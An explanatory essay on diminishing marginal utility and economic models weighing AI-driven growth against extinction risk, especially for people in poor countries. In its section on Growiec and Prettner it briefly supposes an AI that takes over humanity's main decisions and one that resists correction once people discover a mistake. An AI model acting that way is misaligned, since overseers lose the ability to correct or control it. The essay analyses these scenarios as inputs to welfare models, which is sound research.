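# Diminishing marginal utility and the value of AI-driven growth in poor countries

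## Utility from consumption and the value of life

Diminishing marginal utility is the principle that an extra dollar of consumption adds less to a person's well-being the more that person already consumes. Economists have recently applied it to advanced AI, which might make everyone much richer but might also kill everyone. Suppose that running an AI system would raise everyone's consumption by 10% a year, with a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. One person lives on $40,000 a year and another on $800. Should they agree on whether to run it?

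*The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, models the trade-off formally. Jones used the growth and risk figures above as illustrations and described his risk values as made up. A journal version, *The AI Dilemma*, appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024. Most of the analysis concerns an average American, but a short passage notes that people in the poorest countries, and poor people in the United States, would be more willing to risk their lives for much higher living standards. Jones explained why in an interview for *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. He said an extra thousand dollars matters much more to a poor person than to a rich one.

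The $40,000 is Jones's figure for average US consumption per person. The $800, or roughly $2.19 a day, follows from his remark that American living standards are about 50 times those of the least developed nations (own calculation). The World Bank's *Poverty* page puts 811 million people below its extreme-poverty line of $3 a day in 2026, though the Bank adjusts for price differences between countries and the $800 figure is cruder.

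### Utility and its curvature

Utility is a number that stands for how good a period of life is for the person who lives it. In the simplest of these models it depends only on how much the person consumes in a year, c. Marginal utility, u′(c), is the extra utility from a little more consumption, or the slope of the curve that plots utility against consumption. Jones uses a standard formula for that curve:

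u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), when γ is not 1

u(c) = ū + log c, when γ = 1

Measuring c relative to the US average gives the average American c = 1 and the person on $800 c = 0.02. The curvature, γ (gamma), sets how fast marginal utility falls as consumption rises. Under this formula marginal utility equals c^(−γ), so doubling a person's consumption halves their marginal utility if γ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2. At γ = 1, a logarithm replaces the general formula, which would divide by zero. In that case, which economists call log utility, a 10% rise in consumption adds the same utility for a poor person as for a rich one.

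γ also measures a person's attitude to risk. Someone with a curved utility function loses more utility from a $1,000 pay cut than they gain from a $1,000 raise, so they turn down a coin toss between the two. The higher γ is, the better the odds they need to accept. Jones works mainly with values of 1, 2 and 3.

The remaining term, ū ("u-bar"), is a constant. It doesn't affect most economic choices, because a household choosing between a bigger house and longer holidays compares two utilities, and adding the same constant to both doesn't change which is higher. But it does affect choices between life and death. Jones sets the utility of death at zero, an arbitrary starting point for the scale. The level of utility then matters as well as its slope, since a person prefers living to dying only if u(c) is positive. With γ = 2 and no ū, the average American's utility would be −1, and getting richer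 would only bring it closer to zero, so death would be preferable to life at any level of wealth.

Hall and Jones had already used this constant in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007) to explain why Americans spend a growing share of their resources on health. Many earlier papers left it out and so had to restrict their numerical results to values of γ between 0 and 1. Hall and Jones also state that the constant must be large enough to keep utility positive over the whole range of consumption being studied. A constant that is large enough for Americans may be too small for someone living on $800 a year.

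When γ is above 1, the term c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption grows. Utility rises towards ū without ever reaching it, so ū is a ceiling on how good a year of life can be. Log utility rises slowly but has no ceiling. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask how much extinction risk is worth accepting for AI-driven growth, and they find that only utility without a ceiling can overturn their cautious answer. If there is a ceiling, even infinite wealth adds only a limited amount of utility, while extinction takes away all the utility people already have.

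### What a year of life is worth

Weighing growth against death with the formula requires a value for ū, and choosing one requires some evidence of how much people care about staying alive compared with consuming more. The usual evidence is the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the money people will give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. The US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the VSL is $10 million. Researchers infer the VSL from the extra pay for dangerous jobs, spending on car safety options and smoke detectors, and surveys.

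The EPA has proposed replacing the term VSL with "value of mortality risk reduction" to stop people from misreading it as the amount someone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. The VSL can also be used to convert a risk into a sum of money. In an article by Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones estimates that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of losing it is worth $100,000, which is more than a year of US output per person.

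Applying these numbers to AI requires extrapolating to larger risks. The EPA's regulations typically cut people's risk of death by at most 1 in 1,000 a year, and Jones's illustrative extinction risks are ten or twenty times larger. In *The A.I. Dilemma* he uses the VSL only to fix ū, then uses the utility formula to value larger risks. His results for these risks therefore depend on the assumption that people maximise expected utility, under which a 10% chance of dying is exactly ten times as bad as a 1% chance.

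For the United States, Jones takes a VSL of about $10 million for a 40-year-old who might live another 40 years, which comes to $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption.

Both inputs have risen since, but the ratio has hardly changed. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives a VSL of $14.2 million for 2025. Consumption per person that year was $61,285, according to *Personal consumption expenditures per capita* in FRED, the US Federal Reserve's public database. Again assuming 40 remaining years of life, the ratio is 5.8. The same sources give a ratio of 6.3 for 2017, when consumption was close to Jones's $40,000 (own calculations).

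Other choices affect the ratio more than the choice of year does. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, used the same $10 million but divided it by annual consumption of $56,000. This makes a remaining life worth about 180 years of consumption, or 4.5 for each of 40 years. Dividing by 40 also gives a year of life at age 79 the same weight as the coming year. Discounting future years at 1% a year would raise the original ratio to about 7.6 (own calculation). Six is a reasonable round number, give or take perhaps 25%.

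In the models this ratio is called v(c), the value of a year of life:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

The numerator is the utility of a year of life, which is what a person loses by not living it. Dividing by marginal utility, the utility this person gets from an extra dollar, converts that loss into money. Dividing again by c expresses the money in years of the person's own consumption. A 1% chance of losing a year of life is as bad as losing 6% of a year's consumption if v = 6, but only 2% if v = 2.

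A year of life can be worth more than everything a person consumes in it because each extra dollar of consumption adds less utility than the one before. If utility instead rose in a straight line from zero, v, the value of a year of life divided by that year's consumption, would be exactly 1. The last dollars an American spends in a year add little utility, and u′(c) measures only their benefit, while u(c) also includes the much larger benefit of the dollars that paid for food and shelter.

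Substituting the utility formula into the definition gives v(c) = ū × c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ), or ū + log c under log utility. Since v is about 6 at c = 1, ū must be about 6 if γ is 1, 7 if γ is 2 and 6.5 if γ is 3. When γ is 1 or more, v rises with consumption, so a richer person would give up a larger share of consumption to avoid the same risk. The argument about poor countries starts from this result.

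With ū in hand, the ceiling can be put in numbers. These are own calculations from Jones's formula, with v = 6 for the average American:

| Consumption (US average = 1) | Utility with γ = 1 | Utility with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 10.6 | 6.99 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 7 |

If γ is 2, the average American already has six-sevenths of the highest utility that any amount of consumption could bring, so a hundredfold increase in consumption would raise their utility by about a sixth. Under log utility, the same increase would raise it by more than three-quarters.

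### The planner and the sum of deaths

No single person decides whether humanity runs a dangerous AI, so the models need a way to combine many people's interests. They use a planner, an imagined decision-maker who adds up everyone's utility and picks the option with the highest expected total. Growiec and Prettner call theirs a "benevolent social planner". The planner is a way to write down a rule for adding up gains and losses and work out which choice it implies.

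In the simplest version, N people each consume c every year forever, and the planner discounts the future at a yearly rate ρ (rho). Total welfare is then N × u(c)/ρ. If the AI carries a chance p of killing everyone at the start, the expected total is (1 − p) × N × u(c)/ρ, with c at the higher level that the AI makes possible. The planner compares this with the total at the old level of consumption. N and ρ cancel, and because everyone gets the same growth and runs the same risk, the planner chooses what any one of them would choose alone. But if some people live on $800 a year and others on $40,000, the two groups may disagree about the AI, and the planner has to weigh one person's gain against another's risk.

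This way of adding up also determines how bad extinction is. For Jones's planner, the certain death of 10% of the population is as bad as a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each individual faces a 10% chance of death in both cases. Jones concedes that many people feel the two should not count equally, and that their view could lead to stricter limits on acceptable risk. The sum does not separately count the loss of humanity itself, including its languages, sciences and whatever else people have built together.

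Part of that loss can come from people who are not yet born. The planner in *The A.I. Dilemma* counts them, but discounts them more the further in the future they live. Jones's 2025 paper includes a separate term for future generations but sets it to zero in the baseline, so only the deaths of people now alive count against the AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calls a standard "person-affecting" if it counts only existing people and "impersonal" if it also counts all possible future generations. Two models with the same γ and the same value of life can recommend different limits on risk because they count different people.

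American spending on asteroid defence suggests that societies may value their survival at less than the sum of individual lives. In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's 2025 paper, Chevalier (2025) estimates that about $3 billion of this spending reduced the ten-year risk of an impact that would wipe out the US population by 1.2 in 100,000. Across 340 million people, that implies a value of around $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would suggest over the same horizon. The estimate relies on a guess that the programme halved the risk, and Chevalier acknowledges that the public may mind extinction less than the sum of its deaths or may be bad at judging tiny probabilities. Government budgets are also weak evidence of what people value. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not be involved in asteroid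 defence.

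## What a dollar or a percentage gain is worth to a poor person

People who say that growth matters more to the poor may mean that an extra dollar adds more to a poor person's well-being than to a rich person's, or that the same percentage rise in consumption does. The first claim holds whenever marginal utility falls at all, but the second holds only if the curvature, γ, is above 1.

Both results come from the formula for marginal utility, c^(−γ). With the average American at c = 1, an extra dollar is worth c^(−γ) times as much to someone who consumes c. An extra 1% of consumption is a smaller sum for a poorer person, c times the American's sum, so it is worth c × c^(−γ), or c^(1−γ), times as much. For the person on $800 a year, c is 1/50 (own calculations):

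| γ | An extra dollar (average American = 1) | An extra 1% of consumption (average American = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 354 | 7 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 50 |

Under log utility (the γ = 1 row), a 1% gain is worth the same to both people. It gives the poor person $8 and the American $400, but each dollar adds fifty times as much utility for the poor person.

Growth raises consumption by a percentage, so the 10% a year in Jones's example would add $80 to the poor person's consumption in the first year and $4,000 to the American's. His remark that a thousand dollars matters more to a poor person would apply to AI growth only if the growth gave everyone the same sum. Under log utility, his model still has poor people accept more risk, but only because the formula gives them less utility to lose by dying.

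Large gains follow the same rule. Suppose everyone's consumption rises tenfold, which would take about 23 years at Jones's growth rate. Under log utility, both people gain 2.3 units of utility, the logarithm of 10. If γ is 2, the consumption part of utility is −1/c. Moving from $800 to $8,000 raises it from −50 to −5 for the poor person, a gain of 45 units, while the American's rises from −1 to −0.1, a gain of 0.9. The poor person's gain is 50 times as large, as with the 1% rise, because any given percentage rise is worth c^(1−γ) times as much to the poorer person. If γ is 1.5, the gains are 9.7 and 1.4 (own calculations).

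On this scale, a year of life for the average American is worth 6 units, so a gain of 45 units is worth more than seven such years. It's hard to believe that moving one person from $800 to $8,000 a year does that much good every year, which is a reason to be wary of assuming a high γ across a fiftyfold gap in consumption.

### Estimates of γ

Economists can't observe utility directly, so they infer γ from what people choose, how governments tax them and what they report about their lives.

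How people respond to higher wages is directly relevant to the percentage claim. A 1% wage rise lets each hour of work buy 1% more, but it also makes the worker richer, which lowers the marginal utility of each dollar by γ%. If γ is well above 1, an hour's pay becomes less valuable as wages rise, and people should cut their hours. Chetty (2006), in *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, applied this reasoning to 33 sets of estimates of how work responds to wages and to unearned income. The implied γ averaged 0.71 and ranged from 0.15 to 1.78.

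People may keep working despite a high γ if extra consumption makes work less unpleasant. Chetty allowed for this using studies showing that consumption typically drops by less than 10% when people lose their jobs, and the average γ rose only to 0.97. For γ to be above 2, wage rises would have to reduce work more sharply than any of the 33 studies found. If γ is 0.71, a percentage gain is worth about a third as much to the person on $800 as to the American, which is the opposite of the strong claim about poor people and growth.

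Saving behaviour gives higher values of γ. People whose marginal utility falls quickly want to keep their consumption even from year to year, so a higher interest rate does little to make them postpone spending. *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK* (Groom and Maddison, 2018) compares UK consumption growth with real interest rates in each quarter from 1975 to 2011 and estimates γ at 1.58, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.18 to 1.99. The method assumes that households can borrow and lend freely, which most people living on $800 a year can't do.

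Groom and Maddison also inferred γ from UK income tax, on the assumption that the government sets taxes so that everyone gives up the same amount of utility. Under log utility a flat-rate tax would do this, because losing 20% of income would hurt everyone equally. A tax that takes a larger share from higher earners implies a γ above 1:

γ = log(1 − marginal tax rate) / log(1 − average tax rate)

Paying 20% of one's income in tax, and 30% on the last pound earned, would imply a γ of 1.6 (own calculation). Groom and Maddison estimated 1.52 from 134 observations of earnings groups between 2000 and 2010, weighted by the number of taxpayers in each group. They also cite estimates for 20 rich countries, which range from 1 in Ireland to 1.79 in Austria. But tax schedules probably reflect more than well-being. A government that worries about discouraging work will tax high earners less than equal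 sacrifice requires. Testing the equal-sacrifice assumption also requires first assuming a utility function.

Pooling these results with estimates from food demand, insurance and reported well-being, they arrive at 1.5 and reject a value of 1.

Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, estimated γ by comparing household income with self-reported happiness or life satisfaction in six large surveys, which together covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. They adjusted for age, sex, education, marital status and employment, and found the γ that best fitted the answers of people aged 30 to 55. The six estimates ranged from 1.19 to 1.34, and the combined estimate was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.37).

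People answering such surveys may bunch their answers near the top of a 0-to-10 scale, which would make utility look more curved than it is. Layard and colleagues found signs of this in German data, where the answers of happier people varied less around their predicted level. Correcting for it lowered the combined estimate of γ only from 1.26 to 1.24. Because such different surveys agree, this is some of the better evidence on γ. If γ is 1.26, the same percentage gain is worth 2.8 times as much to the person on $800 as to the average American (own calculation).

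*Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than 200 experts on how governments should discount future costs and benefits. Groom and Maddison report that the experts' average value for γ was 1.3 and the median was 1. So at least half of them chose a value at which a percentage gain is worth no more to a poor person than to a rich one. But they chose it for comparing present and future people, and some might have answered differently about rich and poor people alive today.

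Governments also have to pick a number. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026) uses 1.0, although it lists Layard and colleagues' estimate of 1.3 and Groom and Maddison's of 1.5 as plausible. It also warns that its discounting rules may not suit foreign aid projects, since growth rates and catastrophic risks differ between countries. When it published the guidance, the Treasury had already commissioned an independent review of its discount rate, which reported in June. In the technical annexes to the *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) use 1.25 for the main results of a chapter on catastrophic risk.

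Distributional weights apply the idea to rich and poor people alive at the same time. They give more weight to money that goes to households below the median income and less to money that goes to households above it. The 2018 edition of the Treasury's Green Book, its manual for appraising public spending, explains how to calculate such weights and bases them on the estimate by Layard and colleagues. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal regulation, added weights to Circular A-4, its guidance on cost–benefit analysis, in November 2023. The OMB rescinded the revision in February 2025, according to Dudley (2025), in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*. Kenkel, who had submitted comments criticising the draft, notes that an executive order brought back the 2003 version.

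### Risk, time and inequality

These methods don't all measure the same thing. γ can describe how much a person dislikes risk, how much they dislike uneven consumption over time, or how much more a gain should count when it goes to someone poorer. The standard formula uses one number for all three. Groom and Maddison quote a description of the three as "siblings, not triplets", meaning they are related but can have different values.

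In *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited*, Kimball, Reck and colleagues (2024) tested this by asking the same people several kinds of questions. They used a 2005 telephone survey of 278 Americans, 207 of whom answered the questions again six months later.

To measure attitudes to inequality, the interviewers asked whether $1,000 would make a bigger difference to a family like the respondent's than $4,000 would to a similar family with twice the income. Someone who thinks the difference would be equal has a γ of 2. Someone who thinks it would take $8,000 to match the $1,000 has a γ of 3. The average γ was 2.99 when the respondent's own income matched the poorer family's and 2.28 when it matched the richer family's, which suggests that people favour families like their own.

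In the questions about risk, respondents chose between a job with a guaranteed income and one that might double their income or cut it. Their answers gave an average γ of 6.6 and a median of about 5. A person with a γ of 5 would turn down a gamble with equal chances of doubling their lifetime income and cutting it by more than 15% (own calculation). When the possible gain was only 20%, the average γ rose to 24.4, so a single γ doesn't describe even people's attitudes to risk. Questions about whether to pay a bill now or after a large pay rise gave a median γ of only 0.6 for consumption over time.

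Kimball and colleagues conclude that no single γ can serve all these purposes. People who disliked risk more also tended to care more about inequality, but the correlation was only about 0.3. Groom and Maddison reached the opposite conclusion for the UK, where their estimates from different methods did not differ significantly. This is limited evidence for a single γ, because an estimate with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 2.0 is compatible with a fairly wide range of values. The American survey was small, its choices were hypothetical, and its designers admit the questions were hard, but the gap between 0.6 and 5 is too large for confusion alone to explain.

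The right γ therefore depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to risk their own life for higher consumption needs the γ that describes their attitude to risk. A planner comparing a poor person's gain with a rich person's needs the one that describes attitudes to inequality. Using one in place of the other can produce absurd results. With a γ of 5, a 1% gain would be worth about 6 million times as much to the person on $800 as to the average American.

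The table applies the other main estimates to the same two people (own calculations, assuming that γ is constant all the way from $800 to $40,000):

| Evidence | γ | Worth of a 1% gain to the person on $800 (average American = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Work and wages, Chetty | 0.71 to 0.97 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| UK discounting guidance, HM Treasury | 1.0 | 1 |
| Life satisfaction, Layard and colleagues | 1.26 | 2.8 |
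| Average of experts, Drupp and colleagues | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| UK income tax, Groom and Maddison | 1.52 | 7.5 |
| UK saving, Groom and Maddison | 1.58 | 9.8 |
| Questions about inequality, Kimball and colleagues | 2.28 to 2.99 | 150 to 2,400 |

Most of these estimates support a modest version of the claim, in which percentage growth is worth perhaps three to ten times as much to the very poor. Only the inequality questions support a factor of 50 or more, and those compared families whose incomes differed by a factor of two. Getting from $800 to $40,000 takes between five and six doublings, and any error in γ compounds with each one. Kimball and colleagues remark that, for the policies politicians discuss, a γ of 2 almost always gives the same answer as an infinite one. The case for AI growth is more sensitive to γ, since raising it from 1 to 1.5 multiplies the value of a poor person's percentage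 gain by seven.

### Comparing one person's well-being with another's

The ratios in the tables depend on γ and on a further assumption, that the same utility curve applies to everyone. Even a perfect estimate of γ would not show that a dollar means fifty times as much to one person as to another, because γ doesn't fix the size of one person's units of utility relative to anyone else's. If a poor person's utilities were all ten times larger, including the utility of being alive, that person would make exactly the same choices and have the same γ.

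Many economists regard that assumption as a value judgement. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function*, a critique of the American weights, objects that they assume everyone has the same utility function. It also argues that weighting property losses by income would be inefficient. For example, a regulation could pass the test while costing richer households several dollars for every dollar of damage it prevented for poorer ones.

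Layard and colleagues reply with evidence that reported happiness is at least partly comparable. People's ratings of their own happiness correlate with the ratings that friends and strangers give them, and with activity in brain areas linked to good and bad feelings. The ratings also help predict whether people will leave a job or a marriage. This shows that the answers contain information about how people feel, but not that a 7 out of 10 means the same in two countries. Layard and colleagues don't assume that it does. They compare people only with others in the same country and year, partly because Danes might describe the same feeling more positively than Poles, and they let the effect of income on happiness differ between countries. Their γ is therefore better evidence for comparing rich and poor Americans than for comparing an American with someone in one of the poorest countries.

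Another reply is that people often make these comparisons, and agree about them more than one might expect. In the survey by Kimball and colleagues, answers about inequality varied less from person to person than answers about risk, time or giving money to one's children. The averages leave out respondents who denied that $1,000 is worth more to a poor family than to a rich one, but counting them as having a γ of zero would lower the averages only slightly. Agreement among Americans doesn't prove that they are right. Kimball and colleagues accept that philosophy might settle the matter instead, and note that John Rawls's theory of justice amounts to an infinite γ. But they think a democracy should pay attention to what its citizens believe.

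The most persuasive reply is that refusing to compare people still involves a value judgement. A government that adds up dollars treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone, which is the same as setting γ to zero. Anyone choosing a policy that helps some people and endangers others has to weigh them against each other. They may also want to give poor people's well-being extra weight because those people are badly off, on top of the effect of diminishing marginal utility.

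Some of the argument about AI doesn't require comparing one person's well-being with another's. The value of a year of life, v(c), is a person's utility from living divided by their own marginal utility, so the units of utility cancel out. Whether someone on $800 a year would risk their own life for faster growth therefore depends on that person's preferences, not on how their well-being compares with an American's.

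## Economic models of how much extinction risk growth can justify

With values for γ and v(c), economists can calculate how much extinction risk a given amount of growth can justify. Jones does this for the average American with two models. In the first, humanity runs a dangerous AI for a while, then stops and keeps the higher living standards. In the second, it adopts the AI permanently and faces a single chance of extinction at the start.

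### Running the AI for a limited time

The first model needs two new quantities. The AI growth rate, g, is the yearly growth of consumption per person while the AI is in use. The annual extinction risk, δ (delta), is the chance per year that using it ends humanity. Running the AI for T years multiplies consumption by e^(gT) and leaves humanity with a probability e^(−δT) of surviving. As a simplification, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and survivors then consume the same amount, c, every year forever. If consumption starts at c₀, the planner chooses T to maximise

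expected welfare = e^(−δT) × N × u(c)/ρ, where c = c₀ × e^(gT)

Suppose the planner has already decided on some number of years and is considering one more. The extra year raises each person's consumption by about g × c, and each unit of that adds u′(c), so people gain g × c × u′(c) in utility. Against this, there is a chance δ of losing all their utility, which costs δ × u(c). The extra year is worth having if

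g × c × u′(c) > δ × u(c)

Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) leaves g/δ on the left and v(c), the value of a year of life, on the right. Since v(c) rises as people get richer, the planner keeps going until

v(c) = g/δ

Population and the discount rate cancel here too, because N/ρ multiplies both the gain and the loss. A planner who cares a lot about the distant future therefore stops at the same point as one who hardly cares about it.

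With g = 10% and δ = 1%, g/δ is 10. The average American starts with v = 6, so the first year of AI use offers a 10% rise in consumption in exchange for a risk as bad as losing 6% of it. The planner stops when v reaches 10, and γ determines how much growth that takes. Under log utility, v(c) = 6 + log c, so log c has to reach 4, which means consumption must rise 55-fold. If γ is 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 after a rise of only 57%. Jones reports these results:

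| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

For comparison, US GDP per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

If δ is 2% instead, the planner never starts using the AI, whatever the value of γ. The first year still adds 10% to consumption, but the risk is now as bad as losing 12% of consumption. The break-even annual risk is the highest annual extinction risk at which starting to use the AI still raises expected well-being. It equals g/v(c), or about 1.7% for the average American (own calculation). γ doesn't affect this figure, because Jones sets ū so that v is 6 at today's US average for every γ. For Americans, γ affects only when to stop using the AI, but for people who consume far less, it also affects whether to start.

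Log utility strangely implies that the planner accepts a higher total risk of extinction when the AI is safer each year. At an annual risk of 0.5%, the planner runs the AI for 140 years, multiplies consumption by 1.2 million and accepts a 50% chance of extinction. As the annual risk approaches zero, the total risk accepted rises towards 63%. If γ is 2, the total never exceeds about 5.4%, whatever the annual risk (own calculations from Jones's formula). Nobody has evidence about how much people would enjoy consuming a million times more than they do now, so the large risks that log utility seems to justify depend on a guess.

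### Adopting AI for good

An AI that has transformed the economy might be hard to switch off. In his second model, Jones has society decide once. If it adopts the AI, everyone dies immediately with some probability, and otherwise consumption grows at 10% a year forever, compared with 2% without AI. The one-off risk cutoff is the highest single, immediate chance of extinction at which adoption still raises expected well-being:

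cutoff = 1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI)

Growth takes time in this version of the model, so the discount rate matters. Jones uses a rate of 2% a year, half for mortality and half for impatience (after adjusting for births).

The case of γ = 2 shows how the cutoff works. A year of life gives a utility of 7 − 1/c, which approaches a ceiling of 7 as c rises. If utility were always at that ceiling, the discounted total would be 7/0.02, or 350 per person. With growth of 2% a year, the total is lower by 1/(0.02 + 0.02), or 25, which leaves 325. With growth of 10%, it is lower by only 1/(0.02 + 0.10), or about 8, which leaves 342. The ratio of 325 to 342 is 0.951, so adoption is worthwhile if the chance of extinction is below 4.9% (own calculation, which matches Jones's result).

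Infinite consumption, starting immediately, would close the whole gap of 25. That is 7.1% of 350, so nothing that AI does for consumption could justify a higher risk. If γ is 3, Americans are already closer to the ceiling and the limit is lower still. Jones's cutoffs are:

| γ | AI growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

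Jones sets γ to 1.01 to approximate log utility because his formula requires γ to be above 1. If γ were 1 or less, infinite consumption would be worth any risk short of certain extinction. He finds this unappealing and takes it as a point in favour of higher values of γ.

If AI also halved the death rate, the cutoffs at 10% growth would rise to 29% for γ = 2 and 26.5% for γ = 3, because longer lives aren't subject to diminishing marginal utility. Giving future people more weight, with death rates unchanged, lowers the cutoffs for infinite consumption to 3.1% for γ = 2 and 0.9% for γ = 3.

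### How the floor on consumption changes the answer

Growiec and Prettner, in the April 2026 version of their paper, study a more extreme kind of AI that does every economically valuable task better than people and takes over the main decisions. Human work would then no longer limit production, and the economy could grow about as fast as computing hardware can accumulate, a rate they put at 20% to 30% a year. They compare this with growth of 1.75% a year without an AI takeover. In their model, everyone dies at the takeover if the AI's goals conflict with human welfare; otherwise, humanity survives and gets the faster growth.

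With a discount rate of 3% and AI growth of 30%, their planner tolerates a 45% chance of extinction if γ is 1, but only 0.28% if γ is 1.5. (The paper misprints the second figure as 0.0028% in one passage.) They consider a γ of 1.5 realistic and conclude that the planner would probably avoid developing such an AI unless it was almost completely safe.

The 0.28% is surprisingly low. Jones's cutoff is 4.9% even with a γ of 2, which should make the planner more cautious, and with much slower AI growth. Most of the difference comes from how the two papers decide what being alive is worth. Jones fits ū to the value of a statistical life. Growiec and Prettner instead measure consumption, C, as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to survive, and set utility to zero at that floor:

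u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ), or log C when γ = 1

The result then depends on how far above the floor people live today. The 45% figure implies that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the floor (own calculation). If that consumption is an average American's, the floor is roughly a dollar a year, which nobody could live on.

A floor this low implies a very high value of life, because utility rises very steeply just above it. If γ is 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 times a year's consumption. For Jones's average American, that is about $17 million per year of life, compared with the $250,000 he derives from people's actual choices about risk.

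The next table shows how much this matters. The last column keeps all of Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates but replaces their floor with Jones's v = 6 (own calculations, except for the tolerated risks in the second column):

| γ | Tolerated risk, Growiec and Prettner | Value of a year of life that their floor implies | Tolerated risk if v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
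| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

In the last column, a higher γ still makes the planner more cautious, as in Jones's models. But at a γ of 1.5 the planner no longer rejects nearly all risk, so the paper's most cautious results depend on the floor at least as much as on diminishing marginal utility.

Growiec and Prettner also consider later extinction, which Jones leaves out. An AI might start with good goals but resist correction when circumstances change or people discover a mistake. If γ is 1.5, their planner would accept an AI certain to end humanity only if the end was at least 196 years away. Under log utility, 42 years would be enough. If the yearly risk kept rising as people got richer, the planner with a γ of 1.5 would never accept the AI. These results use the same very low floor and probably overstate the caution that Jones's value of life would imply.

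In another respect, both papers may allow too much risk. They treat extinction as an ordinary risk of death that everyone faces at once. But most parents care what happens to their children, who can survive a parent's ordinary death but not extinction. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) explores this difference and suggests that the pay people demand for dangerous jobs, which risk only their own lives, is a lower limit on what they would want for risking everyone's.

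### Risk that rises and then falls with wealth

In the models so far, the planner cannot reduce the extinction risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) adds the option of spending to reduce it. In this model, a society accepts rising risk while it is poor and spends on safety once it is rich.

In their model, technology sets the most that people could consume, A, which grows at a steady rate. The planner lets people consume a fraction x of this and gives up the rest for safety, perhaps by banning risky production methods or paying for systems that detect pandemics early. The annual extinction risk is

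δ = constant × A^α × x^β

The results depend on three assumptions about the exponents:

- α is above 0, so better technology makes the world more dangerous if x stays the same.
- β is above α, so a society that held its consumption constant and put all the proceeds of growth into safety would become safer.
- β is above 1, so the first sacrifices reduce risk the most and later ones achieve less.

At each point, the planner weighs the benefit of slightly more consumption against the added risk to the future. In a poor society, marginal utility is high, and the future is worth less than in a rich society because people expect to consume less in it. The planner therefore chooses to consume everything, so x stays at 1 and the risk rises with technology. Eventually people are rich enough that a little more consumption hardly matters to them, and they have much more to lose, so the planner gives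 up a growing share of potential consumption. Consumption still grows, but more slowly than technology would allow.

Whether this saves humanity in the long run depends on γ. If γ is above 1, the benefit of another 1% of consumption shrinks towards zero as people get richer, while the value of the future approaches a ceiling. The planner therefore accepts less and less risk, and the annual risk falls fast enough to leave a chance of surviving forever. Under log utility (γ = 1), the annual risk also falls, but too slowly to prevent eventual extinction. If γ is below 1, the annual risk settles at a constant level above zero.

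Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with models in which pollution rises and then falls as an economy develops. In their example, γ is 1.5, technology improves by 2% a year and the risk today is 0.1% a year. The risk rises for about another 25 years and then falls, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. They chose some of the numbers to make the curve easy to see, so the 65% isn't a forecast.

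In this model, faster growth can make people safer by shortening the dangerous period. Jumping ahead ten years today would raise the chance of long-run survival by about 0.7 percentage points. This seems to contradict Jones, whose planner can get more growth only by taking more risk.

The two models differ on where the danger comes from. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of using a powerful AI, which builds up each month, from the danger of training a more powerful one, which comes with each step forward. Slowing down adds months of the first danger without reducing the second. In Jones's first model, all the danger comes from steps forward. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that the speed of progress then doesn't affect total risk, and only stopping earlier reduces it. In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticise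 models in which standing still is safe. They argue that if any dangerous technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually above zero and could easily be high.

Their optimism depends on people being able to buy safety. The philosopher David Thorstad objects to an earlier version that Aschenbrenner published alone in 2020, according to *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper. In that version, consumption drives the risk. Thorstad replies that the most worrying risks plausibly come from technological progress. If so, the model gives no strong reason to expect them to fall as societies get richer.

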